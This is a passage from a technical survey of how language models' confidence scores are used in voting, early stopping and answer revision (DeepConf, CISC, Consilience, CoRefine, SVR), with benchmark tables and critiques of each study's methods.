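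The table shows average accuracy over the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Plain majority voting scored 83.0%.

| Confidence measure | Weighted vote, all traces | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| Bottom-10% windows | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Lowest group | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

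As in the ten-trace example, weighting by confidence without discarding any traces barely changed accuracy. Keeping only the most confident 10% of traces raised accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 points, except when the ranking used confidence at the start of the trace.

These averages combine large gains and losses. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT and GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. Keeping the top 10% by whole-trace confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer. They recommend keeping the top 90% when stability matters, but this removes nearly all of the gain.

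#### Stopping weak traces early

The online version saves computation by abandoning weak traces before they finish:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces, and the system records the lowest group confidence of each.
2. The system sets a cutoff that the top 10% of these traces would pass (DeepConf-low) or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. The model writes more traces, and the system stops any trace whose current window falls below the cutoff.
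4. After each trace, the system updates the weighted vote. It stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when it reaches the limit on traces.

The next table compares majority voting over 512 traces with DeepConf-low at the same limit. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, followed by the change in tokens generated.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
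|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 92.5 (−78%) | 82.3 → 86.4 (−69%) | 93.3 → 93.3 (−70%) | 69.8 → 77.6 (−64%) | 72.5 → 71.7 (−65%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 → 86.5 (−61%) | 82.5 → 78.1 (−53%) | 81.0 → 82.7 (−55%) | 60.0 → 62.7 (−46%) | 63.7 → 65.2 (−56%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 → 89.5 (−67%) | 80.1 → 80.2 (−53%) | 93.3 → 92.4 (−56%) | 63.4 → 64.5 (−44%) | 72.2 → 73.0 (−57%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 95.7 (−80%) | 95.4 → 96.1 (−81%) | 87.1 → 87.8 (−74%) | 89.9 → 89.4 (−73%) | not tested |
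| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.0 (−80%) | 97.1 → 97.9 (−85%) | 83.8 → 83.4 (−73%) | 92.8 → 92.0 (−76%) | not tested |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 23 cases and fell in seven, with an average gain of 1.3 points. More than half of the total gain came from DeepSeek-8B, while the two GPT-OSS models gained nothing on average. DeepConf-high stayed within two points of majority voting's accuracy in every case and used 17% to 59% fewer tokens.

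DeepConf saves tokens more consistently than it improves accuracy, but much of the saving comes from the 95% rule. On AIME 2024, majority voting with Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens. DeepConf-high used 194 million when it only stopped weak traces, and 88 million when it also applied the 95% rule. For DeepConf-low, the figures were 140 million and 66 million. Majority voting could also stop once most traces agree, so comparing DeepConf with a system that always generates 512 traces overstates the savings due to confidence.

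The 95% rule also makes the process partly sequential, since the system needs some results before it can decide whether to continue. Sultan and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, instead start all the traces together and periodically drop some. To avoid keeping only near-copies, their method favours traces that the model is confident in and that together cover the whole group's vocabulary. In tests of five models on three mathematics benchmarks, it often cut token use by 10% to 35%.

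### Making small differences count

Another way to stop close scores from cancelling out is to stretch the differences before voting. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call their version confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). It gives trace i, with confidence c_i, the weight

exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T)

and returns the answer with the largest total weight. The temperature T controls how much confidence matters. A very high T gives every trace the same weight, as in majority voting, while a T close to zero selects the single most confident trace. In the ten-trace example, T = 5 makes a vote at 17 count 1.82 times as much as a vote at 14. The right answer then wins by 7.3 to 6, in units of one vote at 14.

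The best T depends on the model and the confidence measure, so Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it on 10% of their data. They tested nine Gemma2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets and two broader reasoning datasets. To compute their best measure, P(True), they prompted the model to rate its finished answer as 0 or 1 and took the probability it gave to "1". With P(True), ten samples matched the accuracy of majority voting with 18.6 samples, a 46% reduction. With five samples, the reduction was 41%.

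The gain in accuracy was much smaller. With ten samples each, CISC was 1.1% more accurate than majority voting in relative terms. Majority voting improves slowly after the first few samples, so it may need many more to match even a small gain.

CISC also shows why ordinary calibration tests are a poor guide to choosing a confidence measure for voting. In the table, within-question discrimination is how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question, with chance at about 50%. Taubenfeld and colleagues rescaled each measure before computing its calibration error.

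| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saved the fewest samples, because it hardly distinguished between answers to the same question. Even P(True) ranked the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one in more than a third of pairs, so it works better as a weight in a vote than as a way to pick a single answer.

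Stated confidence can still help when token probabilities are unavailable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-nano with 16 samples per question on eight classification tasks. Weighting votes by the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10 beat both majority voting and weighting by a three-level confidence scale.

The extra compute CISC needs depends on how a system obtains the confidence scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues had the generator continue from its own answer, which added about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, describe a set-up that needs more compute because a separate call to a language model scores each trace. They grouped similar traces and scored fewer of them, which used 47% fewer tokens than CISC with equal or better accuracy. The saving would be much smaller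 for a system that already scores its traces with few extra tokens.

### Why later tests found smaller gains

Two later tests of DeepConf with smaller models and fewer traces found little benefit, and its strict filter often made results worse. Liu and colleagues included DeepConf in the previous section's comparison, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 128 traces per question. Keeping the most confident 90% of traces changed the result by at most one of the 300 test questions on each benchmark. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with two, four or eight traces.

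The table shows the effect of keeping the top 10% by tail confidence, in percentage points compared with majority voting. The last row uses eight traces, with confidence calculated over the last 64 tokens because the answers were short.

| Test | Models | Traces sampled | Traces kept | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Five, 8 to 120 billion parameters | 512 | About 51 | +1.5 on average, from −6.9 to +14.3 |
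| Liu and colleagues | One, 1.5 billion | 128 | About 13 | −1.0 on GSM8K and MATH, −7.0 on MMLU |
| Li and colleagues | One, 0.5 billion | 8 | 1 | −8.1 on GSM8K, −1.5 on MMLU-Pro |

Liu and colleagues blame the smaller budget, since a vote among 13 traces is less reliable than one among 51. This is clearly part of the problem with eight traces, where the filter leaves only one and there is no vote. On GSM8K with eight traces, every filtered version that Li and colleagues tried scored between 19.7% and 26.6%, compared with 31.6% for majority voting.

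Filtering does not always hurt accuracy when the sampling budget is small. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues with 32 traces, Qwen3-32B scored 87.9% on AIME 2024 with DeepConf-low and 87.5% with DeepConf-high, even though DeepConf-low is stricter and left only a few traces for the vote.

Another difference is how much room there was to improve. Majority voting by the 1.5-billion-parameter model was already right on 280 of the 300 GSM8K questions, so a filter could correct at most 20 answers but could turn as many as 280 correct answers wrong. The high starting accuracy of the GPT-OSS models may also explain why they gained so little from DeepConf.

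The model's training matters too. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, so it is the same size as the ordinary Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2025, keeping the top 10% of sampled answers by tail confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy by 5.1 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 6.9. A filter that works on one model therefore needs to be retested on another, using problems with known answers.

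Li and colleagues found small gains from weighting votes by confidence. The best DeepConf variant beat majority voting by 1.6 to 2.4 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 to 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they are for whichever of about 30 variants scored highest on the test questions. The results are also noisy. When only one trace remains, weighted and unweighted voting should return the same answer, but their reported scores differ by up to 2.3 points on GSM8K. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, raised majority voting's score on GSM8K by 10 to 11 points without using confidence.

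Results on other tests are mixed. On the web-browsing benchmark WebArena-Lite, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant with ten samples and 43.2% for majority voting. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports larger gains from using confidence. Its method, which weights each vote by how much confidence rises over the trace, beat majority voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf's top-10% tail filter by 1.7%. The tail filter must therefore have beaten majority voting by nearly 4%.

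### Answers that cannot be counted as votes

To vote, a system must be able to tell which answers match. Two correct programs can have different text, so a system without tests usually has to pick one program instead of voting. Picking the one the model is most confident in can be worse than picking at random.

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Correct programs had higher average confidence overall. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, average confidence was 9.03 for wrong programs and 8.79 for correct ones. Wrong programs also had more of the extremely high scores, which best-of-N selects.

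Kong and colleagues suggest that a model which is very confident from the start has settled on one approach too early, while a good solution to a hard problem begins with some uncertainty and ends with little. Their method, Consilience, selects the trace with the highest value of

final confidence − 3 × initial confidence

Each term is an average over 20% of the reasoning, or over 2,048 tokens in another version. The method skips the first 5%, which is nearly the same in every trace, and usually leaves out the text after the reasoning, which mostly restates the conclusion. A trace whose confidence starts at 12 and ends at 14 scores −22, while one that starts at 10 and ends at 13 scores −17. Consilience picks the second, even though the first is more confident at both the start and the end.

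The table shows accuracy in per cent when each rule picks one of 64 samples. The last-20% rule adapts DeepConf's tail confidence to pick a single answer, so it does not test DeepConf's voting. Consilience uses the 20% version throughout.

| Benchmark and model | Average single sample | Highest average confidence | Highest confidence in last 20% | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7 | 64.5 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
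| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.6 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

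Picking the answer with the highest average confidence did worse than a typical single sample in seven of the eight cases. Consilience beat each of these baselines in seven of the eight cases, with an average gain of 2.5 points over a single sample. Kong and colleagues chose the multiplier of 3 and the window size using Qwen3-Next-80B on LiveCodeBench, so the result for that model and benchmark is not an independent test.

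Most of Consilience's benefit on LiveCodeBench came from medium-difficulty problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, it picked a correct program for 88.6% of these, compared with 74.9% when choosing by highest average confidence. On the hardest third of problems, the figures were 17.2% and 13.4%. On easy problems, almost any choice was right. Kong and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where choosing traces with confident openings improved results. They think problem difficulty explains the difference, since early confidence is a good sign when the problem really is easy.

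Consilience was also used in a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Whenever the agent was about to make a large edit, it sampled 32 versions and Consilience chose one. The share of tasks solved rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The Qwen run took 18 hours instead of 8.

When answers can be matched, voting is still better than picking one trace. On HMMT, majority voting scored 92.7% with GPT-OSS-20B and 57.0% with Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with 78.0% and 52.0% for Consilience. Adding confidence to the vote made little difference. Kong and colleagues tried Borda voting, in which the trace ranked r-th of N by confidence gets (N − r + 1)^p votes and p sets how strongly rank counts. When traces were ranked by average confidence, the best setting scored 93.3% and 57.3%.

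## Using confidence to decide when to stop, revise or start again

The voting methods in the previous section treat each attempt as independent. A system can also work on one answer at a time and use confidence to decide whether to return it, revise it, or try a different approach. The rule or small model that makes this decision is called a controller.

Jin and colleagues compare confidence to a robot's wheel sensors, which may measure its position inaccurately but still help it decide when to turn. The comparison fits some decisions better than others. A rough confidence estimate may be enough to choose between two kinds of revision, but stopping means accepting the current answer, so a controller that stops on wrong answers has the same problem as any other verifier with false positives.

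### How CoRefine works

Jin and colleagues' system, CoRefine, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small controller:

1. The model writes a trace, and the system records the token confidence at every position.
2. The system divides the trace into 16 equal parts and averages the confidence in each.
3. A network with about 211,000 parameters reads the 16 averages and gives a probability to each of three actions: HALT, RETHINK and ALTERNATIVE. The system takes the likeliest action.
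4. HALT returns the current answer. The other two actions start a new attempt, with a prompt that carries over a summary of the earlier ones.
5. The process repeats for up to 20 attempts. If the controller never halts, the system returns the last answer.

Averaging removes a lot of detail, since a trace often has 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Jin and colleagues found that the controller was less accurate with finer divisions or the full sequence, probably because confidence varies so much from one token to the next. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters along the sequence and can recognise a pattern, such as a dip followed by a recovery, wherever it occurs.

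The summary keeps only each attempt's final answer and main intermediate steps, which cuts the length by 90% to 95%. For RETHINK, the prompt also includes roughly the last 800 tokens of the previous trace and an instruction to check its calculations and logic. If a trace for √(y − 1) = 4 had ended with y = 15, the model might then notice that it had subtracted 1 from 16 instead of adding it. For ALTERNATIVE, the instruction is to use a completely different method.

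A second version, CoRefine Tree, starts with several traces in parallel, usually four. Each trace that the controller does not accept leads to two new attempts, for up to three rounds. The system stops when more than half of the controller's decisions are HALT, or when exactly half are and the halted traces agree. It then takes a vote among the halted traces. A full tree would have 60 traces, but the system used five to seven on average.

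### How the controller learns

The training data consist of traces labelled with the action the controller should have taken. A trace with a correct answer gets the label HALT. A wrong trace from a sequence of attempts gets RETHINK if a later attempt succeeded with the same approach, and ALTERNATIVE if success required a different one.

Many wrong traces came from independent sampling, so they had no later attempts. Jin and colleagues labelled these traces using their confidence values. They assigned RETHINK when confidence fell, or dropped late after a stable start, and ALTERNATIVE when it was highly variable.

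The controller's training looks circular because its labels partly come from its own input. Jin and colleagues reply that 67% to 72% of the traces are correct and get their labels from the answer key. They add that about 40% of the training data come from sequences with known outcomes, which can correct the rough starting point that the confidence rules provide.

Their reply is convincing for the decision to halt, which depends on the answer key, but less so for the choice between RETHINK and ALTERNATIVE. On the independently sampled traces, the controller can score well just by reproducing the confidence rules, even if those rules don't pick the better action. The labels from sequences also have a weakness, because a successful RETHINK does not show that ALTERNATIVE would have failed. Jin and colleagues varied the controller's inputs, its network and the summaries, but did not test whether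 choosing between the two prompts works better than always using one of them.

The controllers chose the labelled action for about 84% of the validation traces, whereas always choosing HALT would have been right for 68% of the traces from DeepSeek-8B and 74% of those from Qwen3-32B. From the published precision and recall, we can calculate the controllers' error rates as verifiers of single traces. For DeepSeek-8B, the controller rejected 3.5% of correct traces (ρ−) but accepted about 37% of wrong ones (ρ+). For Qwen3-32B, both rates were about 15%.

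Confidence also changes from one attempt to the next, which complicates the controller's task. In one set of training data, average token confidence was 15.65 on the first attempt, 12.94 on the second and 8–9 after that. Adjusting for the attempt number reduced the average number of attempts from 2.4–5.0 to 1.1–1.6, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Accuracy, tokens and time

Jin and colleagues tested CoRefine on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025, the four competitions that Fu and colleagues used for DeepConf. They used DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-32B and PaCoRe-8B, a reasoning model with better-calibrated token probabilities. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four competitions and five runs.

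| Method | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | PaCoRe-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 74.4 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| Majority vote of 20 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| DeepConf with 20 | 88.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Majority vote of 512 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 88.5 |
| DeepConf with 512 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 89.2 |
| CoRefine | 86.2 | 80.9 | 85.2 |
| CoRefine Tree | 88.3 | 82.7 | 88.5 |

CoRefine was far more accurate than a single trace and about as accurate as a majority vote over 20 traces. CoRefine Tree was slightly better than DeepConf with 20 traces and about equal to DeepConf with 512.

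Most differences between the methods are too small to interpret. Each competition has only 30 problems, so Jin and colleagues recommend treating differences below 6.6 percentage points, about two problems, as ties. By that standard, CoRefine beat a majority vote over 20 traces in only one of the 12 combinations of model and competition. That was DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, where CoRefine scored 81.3% and the majority vote scored 72.6%. DeepConf scored 82.0% there with 20 traces and without revising answers, so revision was not needed for a gain of that size.

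Jin and colleagues put most emphasis on a 190-fold reduction, which is the ratio of 512 sampled traces to CoRefine's average of 2.7 attempts. The reduction in tokens for DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold, depending on the competition. But a baseline of 512 samples is unnecessarily large, since a majority vote of 20 did better for DeepSeek-8B and almost equally well for Qwen3-32B. The next table therefore compares CoRefine's total tokens and running time with those of a majority vote of 20.

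| Method | DeepSeek-8B tokens | DeepSeek-8B time | Qwen3-32B tokens | Qwen3-32B time | PaCoRe-8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf with 20 | −24% | −26% | −35% | +13% | −11% |
| CoRefine | −73% | −29% | −84% | −6% | −40% |
| CoRefine Tree | −68% | −58% | −75% | −43% | −83% |

These savings are still substantial, but CoRefine saved much less time than tokens because its attempts run one after another. With Qwen3-32B, it took over 35% longer than majority voting on two of the four competitions. CoRefine Tree runs some attempts in parallel, and the claimed 63% saving in time is its best result, on BRUMO with DeepSeek-8B.

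As with DeepConf, stopping a majority vote once several traces agree might achieve some of the same saving without a controller, but the comparison does not include that method.

#### Overlap between training and test problems

Jin and colleagues say they trained the controllers on 30% of the problems and reserved the other 70% for evaluation, which would leave 21 test problems per competition. However, their analysis of halting covers all 30 problems, and the main accuracy figures also fit five runs on 30 problems rather than 21. The reported results therefore seem to include problems that supplied training traces.

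The validation figures may have a similar flaw. The 12,060 traces from DeepSeek-8B came from about 36 problems, and Jin and colleagues describe splitting the data by trace. Traces of the same problem could then appear in both the training and validation sets, which would make the task easier than judging traces of a new problem.

There is some evidence that the controllers work on competitions they were not trained on. Jin and colleagues trained four more controllers, each on 228 traces from a different competition, and tested each one on all four competitions. The controllers chose the right action 94.6% of the time on competitions they had not trained on, almost as often as on the ones they had. However, each test set had only about 34 traces, and all the traces came from DeepSeek-8B working on competition mathematics.

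### How reliable a halt is

CoRefine Tree's most promising result is its precision on problems where at least half of the controller's decisions were HALT. With DeepSeek-8B, 94 of the 120 problems met this condition, and the final answer was right on 87 of them (92.6%). It was right on all 25 such problems from AIME 2024, 23 of 24 from AIME 2025, 23 of 25 from BRUMO and 16 of 20 from HMMT.

The other figures for this run imply that at most 15 of the remaining 26 answers were right, or 58%. Answers given after a halt were therefore more reliable than the others. But precision was lowest on HMMT, the hardest competition, where one in five of these answers was wrong. Agreement between the traces might have identified many of the same reliable answers, but Jin and colleagues do not compare the two signals.

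Their reported results are also inconsistent, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. In the halting analysis, CoRefine Tree could have solved at most 22 of the 30 HMMT problems, or 73%, but the main results put it at 82.7%. The standard controller scores 70.0% on BRUMO in an appendix, but 86.7% for every model in the main results.

Jin and colleagues also describe "zero false HALTs" as the controller's most important safety guarantee. Their evidence is that the controller never accepted a wrong answer on three example problems, each with a tree of 15 traces. On other problems, it accepted the seven wrong answers described above. In their appendix, they report false halts in about 5% of cases, and on the DeepSeek-8B validation traces, about 15% of HALT decisions were wrong.

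### Deciding whether to accept a refusal

Jin and colleagues also tried to teach a controller to recognize when a model's refusal to answer is justified. They used 205 multiple-choice questions from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and added a fifth option, "Insufficient information". With four options, Qwen3-32B got 38.5% right. With the fifth, it refused in 89.5% of its traces, and accuracy fell to 3.4%.

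The new controller had a fourth action, REFUSE, which accepted the model's refusal. If the controller chose to try again, the next prompt removed the refusal option and told the model to commit to an answer. Accuracy rose to 16.3% for Qwen3-32B and 23.4% for DeepSeek-8B. Guessing among five options would average 20%, and on 205 questions it would usually score between about 15% and 25%. Both scores are in that range, so they do not show that the controller recognised which refusals to challenge. For Qwen3-32B, leaving out the refusal option altogether worked much better.

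The training data weaken the result further. They included 32 traces from each of the 205 test questions. For refusals, Jin and colleagues assigned the labels by average confidence, with ALTERNATIVE for values of 10.5 or less, REFUSE for values above 11.5, and RETHINK for those in between. The charge of circularity is justified here, because the controller was learning thresholds that they had applied to its own input.

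### Training the model to judge each attempt

CoRefine's controller can only use the confidence that the language model already produces. *SVR* (self-verifying refinement; Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trains the model to produce a better stopping signal. On each turn, the model gives a solution, a verdict on it (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The system stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise, it shows the model the problem again, with a shortened copy of the model's last attempt and the model's assessment of it, for up to ten turns.

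Chen and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, using an answer key to calculate rewards. In each training run, the model wrote three turns regardless of its verdicts, so mistakenly judging an early answer correct could not end the run early. Fixing a wrong answer or keeping a right one added 0.3 to the reward. Failing again subtracted 0.3, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracted 0.8. The model also received separate rewards for correct solutions, proper formatting and accurate self-assessment.

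The self-assessment reward starts from the Brier score, as in the method by Damani and colleagues described earlier. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the basic reward is 0.5 × [1 − (q − c)²]. The verdict then changes it:

| Answer | Verdict | Adjustment | Total at the confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | +0.3q | 0.77 at q = 0.9 |
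| Wrong | Correct | −0.8q | −0.63 at q = 0.9 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | +0.2 | 0.70 at q = 0.1 |
| Right | Incorrect | None | 0.10 at q = 0.1 |

The penalty in the second row is large because a false positive ends the process with a wrong answer. A false negative usually just leads to another turn, though the model may change the correct answer to a wrong one in that turn.

These adjustments mean that honest confidence no longer earns the most. If an answer has probability p of being right and the verdict is "correct", the average self-assessment reward is highest at

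q = 2.1p − 0.8

with q limited to the range from 0 to 1. An answer with an 80% chance of being right should get a stated confidence of 88%, and one with a 60% chance should get 46%. The reward pushes confidence towards the extremes, which makes the decision to stop clearer but the number less suitable as a probability. A model that maximised this reward would reach the threshold of 0.85 when its answer had about a 79% chance of being right.

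#### Results on seven benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), GSM8K and MATH. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. They used the MATH version for five of these. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model to answer in a single turn. Murphy trains a model to revise over several turns. Apart from SVR, it was the strongest multi-turn method that received no outside feedback.

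| Method | Accuracy | Turns or samples | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 1 | Not given |
| Murphy | 48.8% | 10 | Not given |
| Revision with true scores as feedback | 51.9% | 10 | Not given |
| GRPO, majority vote of 5 | 52.9% | 5 | 8,800 |
| GRPO, majority vote of 10 | 56.4% | 10 | 17,500 |
| SVR, always stopping after turn 1 | 44.9% | 1 | Not given |
| SVR, always stopping after turn 10 | 45.0% | 10 | Not given |
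| SVR with its own stopping rule | 56.3% | 2.99 on average | 8,560 |

SVR matched a majority vote of ten with about half the tokens. Two more training runs gave 55.1% and 55.5%, so the result was fairly stable. SVR also beat the version that received true scores, but that version always continued for ten turns, even after a score had shown that its answer was right. Stopping at that point would clearly have improved it.

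The stopping rule accounts for most of SVR's gain. Stopping after a fixed number of turns, from one to ten, never gave more than 45.0% accuracy, because while correcting its mistakes, the model also changed many right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 79.8% after the first turn to 68.2% after the second. The model gave the right answer at least once in ten turns on 92.5% of the problems, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6%.

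SVR still accepted many wrong answers. It stopped before the tenth turn on 86.3% of the problems, and about 35% of those answers were wrong (29.9% of all problems). The error rate for early stops was about 6% on Countdown, where a model can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, and about 54% on MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science problems. On GSM8K, SVR usually accepted its first answer, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.505, barely above chance. It scored 81.3%, while a perfect stopping rule could have reached 92.5%.

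Accuracy also varied unexpectedly with the confidence threshold, rising from 53.9% at 0.80 to 56.3% at 0.85, then falling to 51.9% at 0.90. Over half of that drop came from AIME 2026, where correct answers fell from six to one out of 30. Chance probably played a part. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a higher threshold should only have delayed stopping. But the average number of turns fell from 3.15 at 0.90 to 2.97 at 0.95, so the runs must have differed in some other way. Accuracy averaged 53.4% across the nine thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried besides 0.85, which may be a safer estimate of accuracy for a threshold chosen in advance.

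Both parts of the self-assessment were useful. A version trained to give only a verdict scored 52.9%, and one trained to give only its confidence scored 48.2% and took twice as many turns as the full system.

### What a revision is worth

SVR's fixed-turn results show that further revision can do as much harm as good. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) distinguishes between using confidence to judge answers and using it to correct them. A confidence score might rank right answers above wrong ones, or help a system decide which answers to withhold, but neither ability shows that acting on the score will turn wrong answers into right ones.

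The net gain from revising is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers broken. For n revised answers, this is

net gain = n × [e × r − (1 − e) × h]

where e is the share of these answers that were wrong, r is the share of the wrong ones that revision fixes, and h is the share of the right ones that it breaks.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and revises the 30 least confident. Of these, 20 are wrong and 10 are right. Revision fixes 5 of the wrong answers and breaks 2 of the right ones, for a net gain of 3 right answers. Here e is 2/3, r is 1/4 and h is 1/5, so each revision gains 0.1 right answers on average. If the resources used by one revision are worth more than a tenth of a right answer, the system should not revise.

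Better confidence scores could help only a little in this example. A score that picked out the same 20 wrong answers and none of the right ones would raise the net gain from 3 to 5. Doubling the share of wrong answers that revision fixes would instead raise it from 3 to 8. If revision only replaced wrong answers with other wrong ones, there would be no gain even with a perfect AUROC of 1.

The formula also explains SVR's drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Revising every answer after the first turn lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Since 79.8% of the answers were initially right, revision must have made at least 14.5% of those wrong. So few answers were wrong initially that correcting some of them couldn't make up for even a modest rate of new errors.

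### Revising or sampling afresh

Even when revision has a positive net gain, a new attempt may be a better use of the same computation. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using ARR, a method that uses no confidence score. ARR starts with four sampled solutions and asks the model to revise each one, always choosing the most likely next token. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, repeating the request would change nothing, so ARR keeps that answer as a vote and starts a new solution in its place. The final answer is the majority vote.

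If a revision leaves a solution unchanged, more revision is pointless, though the solution may still be wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 49% of first revisions on MATH-500 left the solution unchanged. ARR reached 84.6% on this benchmark, the same as majority voting with equal computation. A version that revised the four original solutions without starting new ones reached 81.5%.

ARR's main advantage was speed. On a subset of MATH-500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per problem, compared with 176.5 for majority voting. ARR was faster because much of a revision repeats the previous text, which the model can check in parallel instead of generating token by token. But on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, majority voting was up to 7.3 points more accurate at the largest budget.

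Bilal and colleagues found that the balance of fixes and breakages predicted whether ARR or majority voting would do better. For each combination of model and benchmark, they calculated this balance as fixes minus breakages, divided by all revisions. It had a correlation of 0.76 with ARR's advantage over majority voting. ARR was 1.3 points better on average when the balance was above 0.25%, while majority voting was 8.7 points better when breakages outnumbered fixes. A designer can measure this balance on problems with known answers before adding a revision step.

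Training can change that balance. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-2B often wrote revisions that contained only a final answer, and ARR scored 15 to 24 points lower than majority voting on two mathematics benchmarks. Chen and colleagues started from the same model for SVR, so SVR's results depend on training the model to revise its answers as well as judge them.

The comparison also included ConMA, a controller based on confidence. It samples a group of traces, keeps the answers with the highest token confidence, and continues until only one answer remains. At the largest budget, it used about half of the available computation but was 1.2 to 9.5 points less accurate than ARR. Bilal and colleagues suggest that it stopped too early.

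### Good rankings that change nothing

In one of Sethi's own experiments, a score ranked answers well but did not improve any of them. Qwen2.5-3B played a text game about completing tasks in a simulated house. Before each action, a checker prompted the model with three rewordings of the same question and measured how often it chose the same action. If fewer than half of the replies agreed, the system replaced the action with a new random sample.

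Average agreement over a game predicted success almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But the model succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with and without the checker. In a larger run with three attempts per task, both versions succeeded on the same 33 of 90 attempts, though using the checker took 4.32 times as many calls to the model. Sethi calculates that the experiment was small enough to have missed an average effect of up to 10.9 percentage points. There is also no record of how often the checker replaced an action, so the replacements may have been useless or just rare.

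A second experiment did record this, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 60 GSM8K problems and 60 house tasks. On GSM8K, the three controllers that could replace an answer never did. Accuracy was 93.3% without them and 95.0% with them, a difference of one problem. When Sethi sent that problem to the model repeatedly with identical settings, the answers varied, so the difference was probably due to chance.

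On the house tasks, the same controllers replaced 1.3% to 4.3% of actions, and success rose from 86.7% to between 90.0% and 91.7%. A simpler method did best, with 93.3%. It took two samples and added up to two more if they disagreed. The controllers improved only tasks that voting methods without a checker also improved, so their confidence scores had no clear benefit of their own.

Sethi also shows that the GSM8K test could not have detected a working controller. The model got only four problems wrong without one, but a standard statistical test on paired results needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. Fixing all four mistakes without introducing new ones would have given a p-value of 0.125. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of five percentage points, the GSM8K test would have needed 157 problems.

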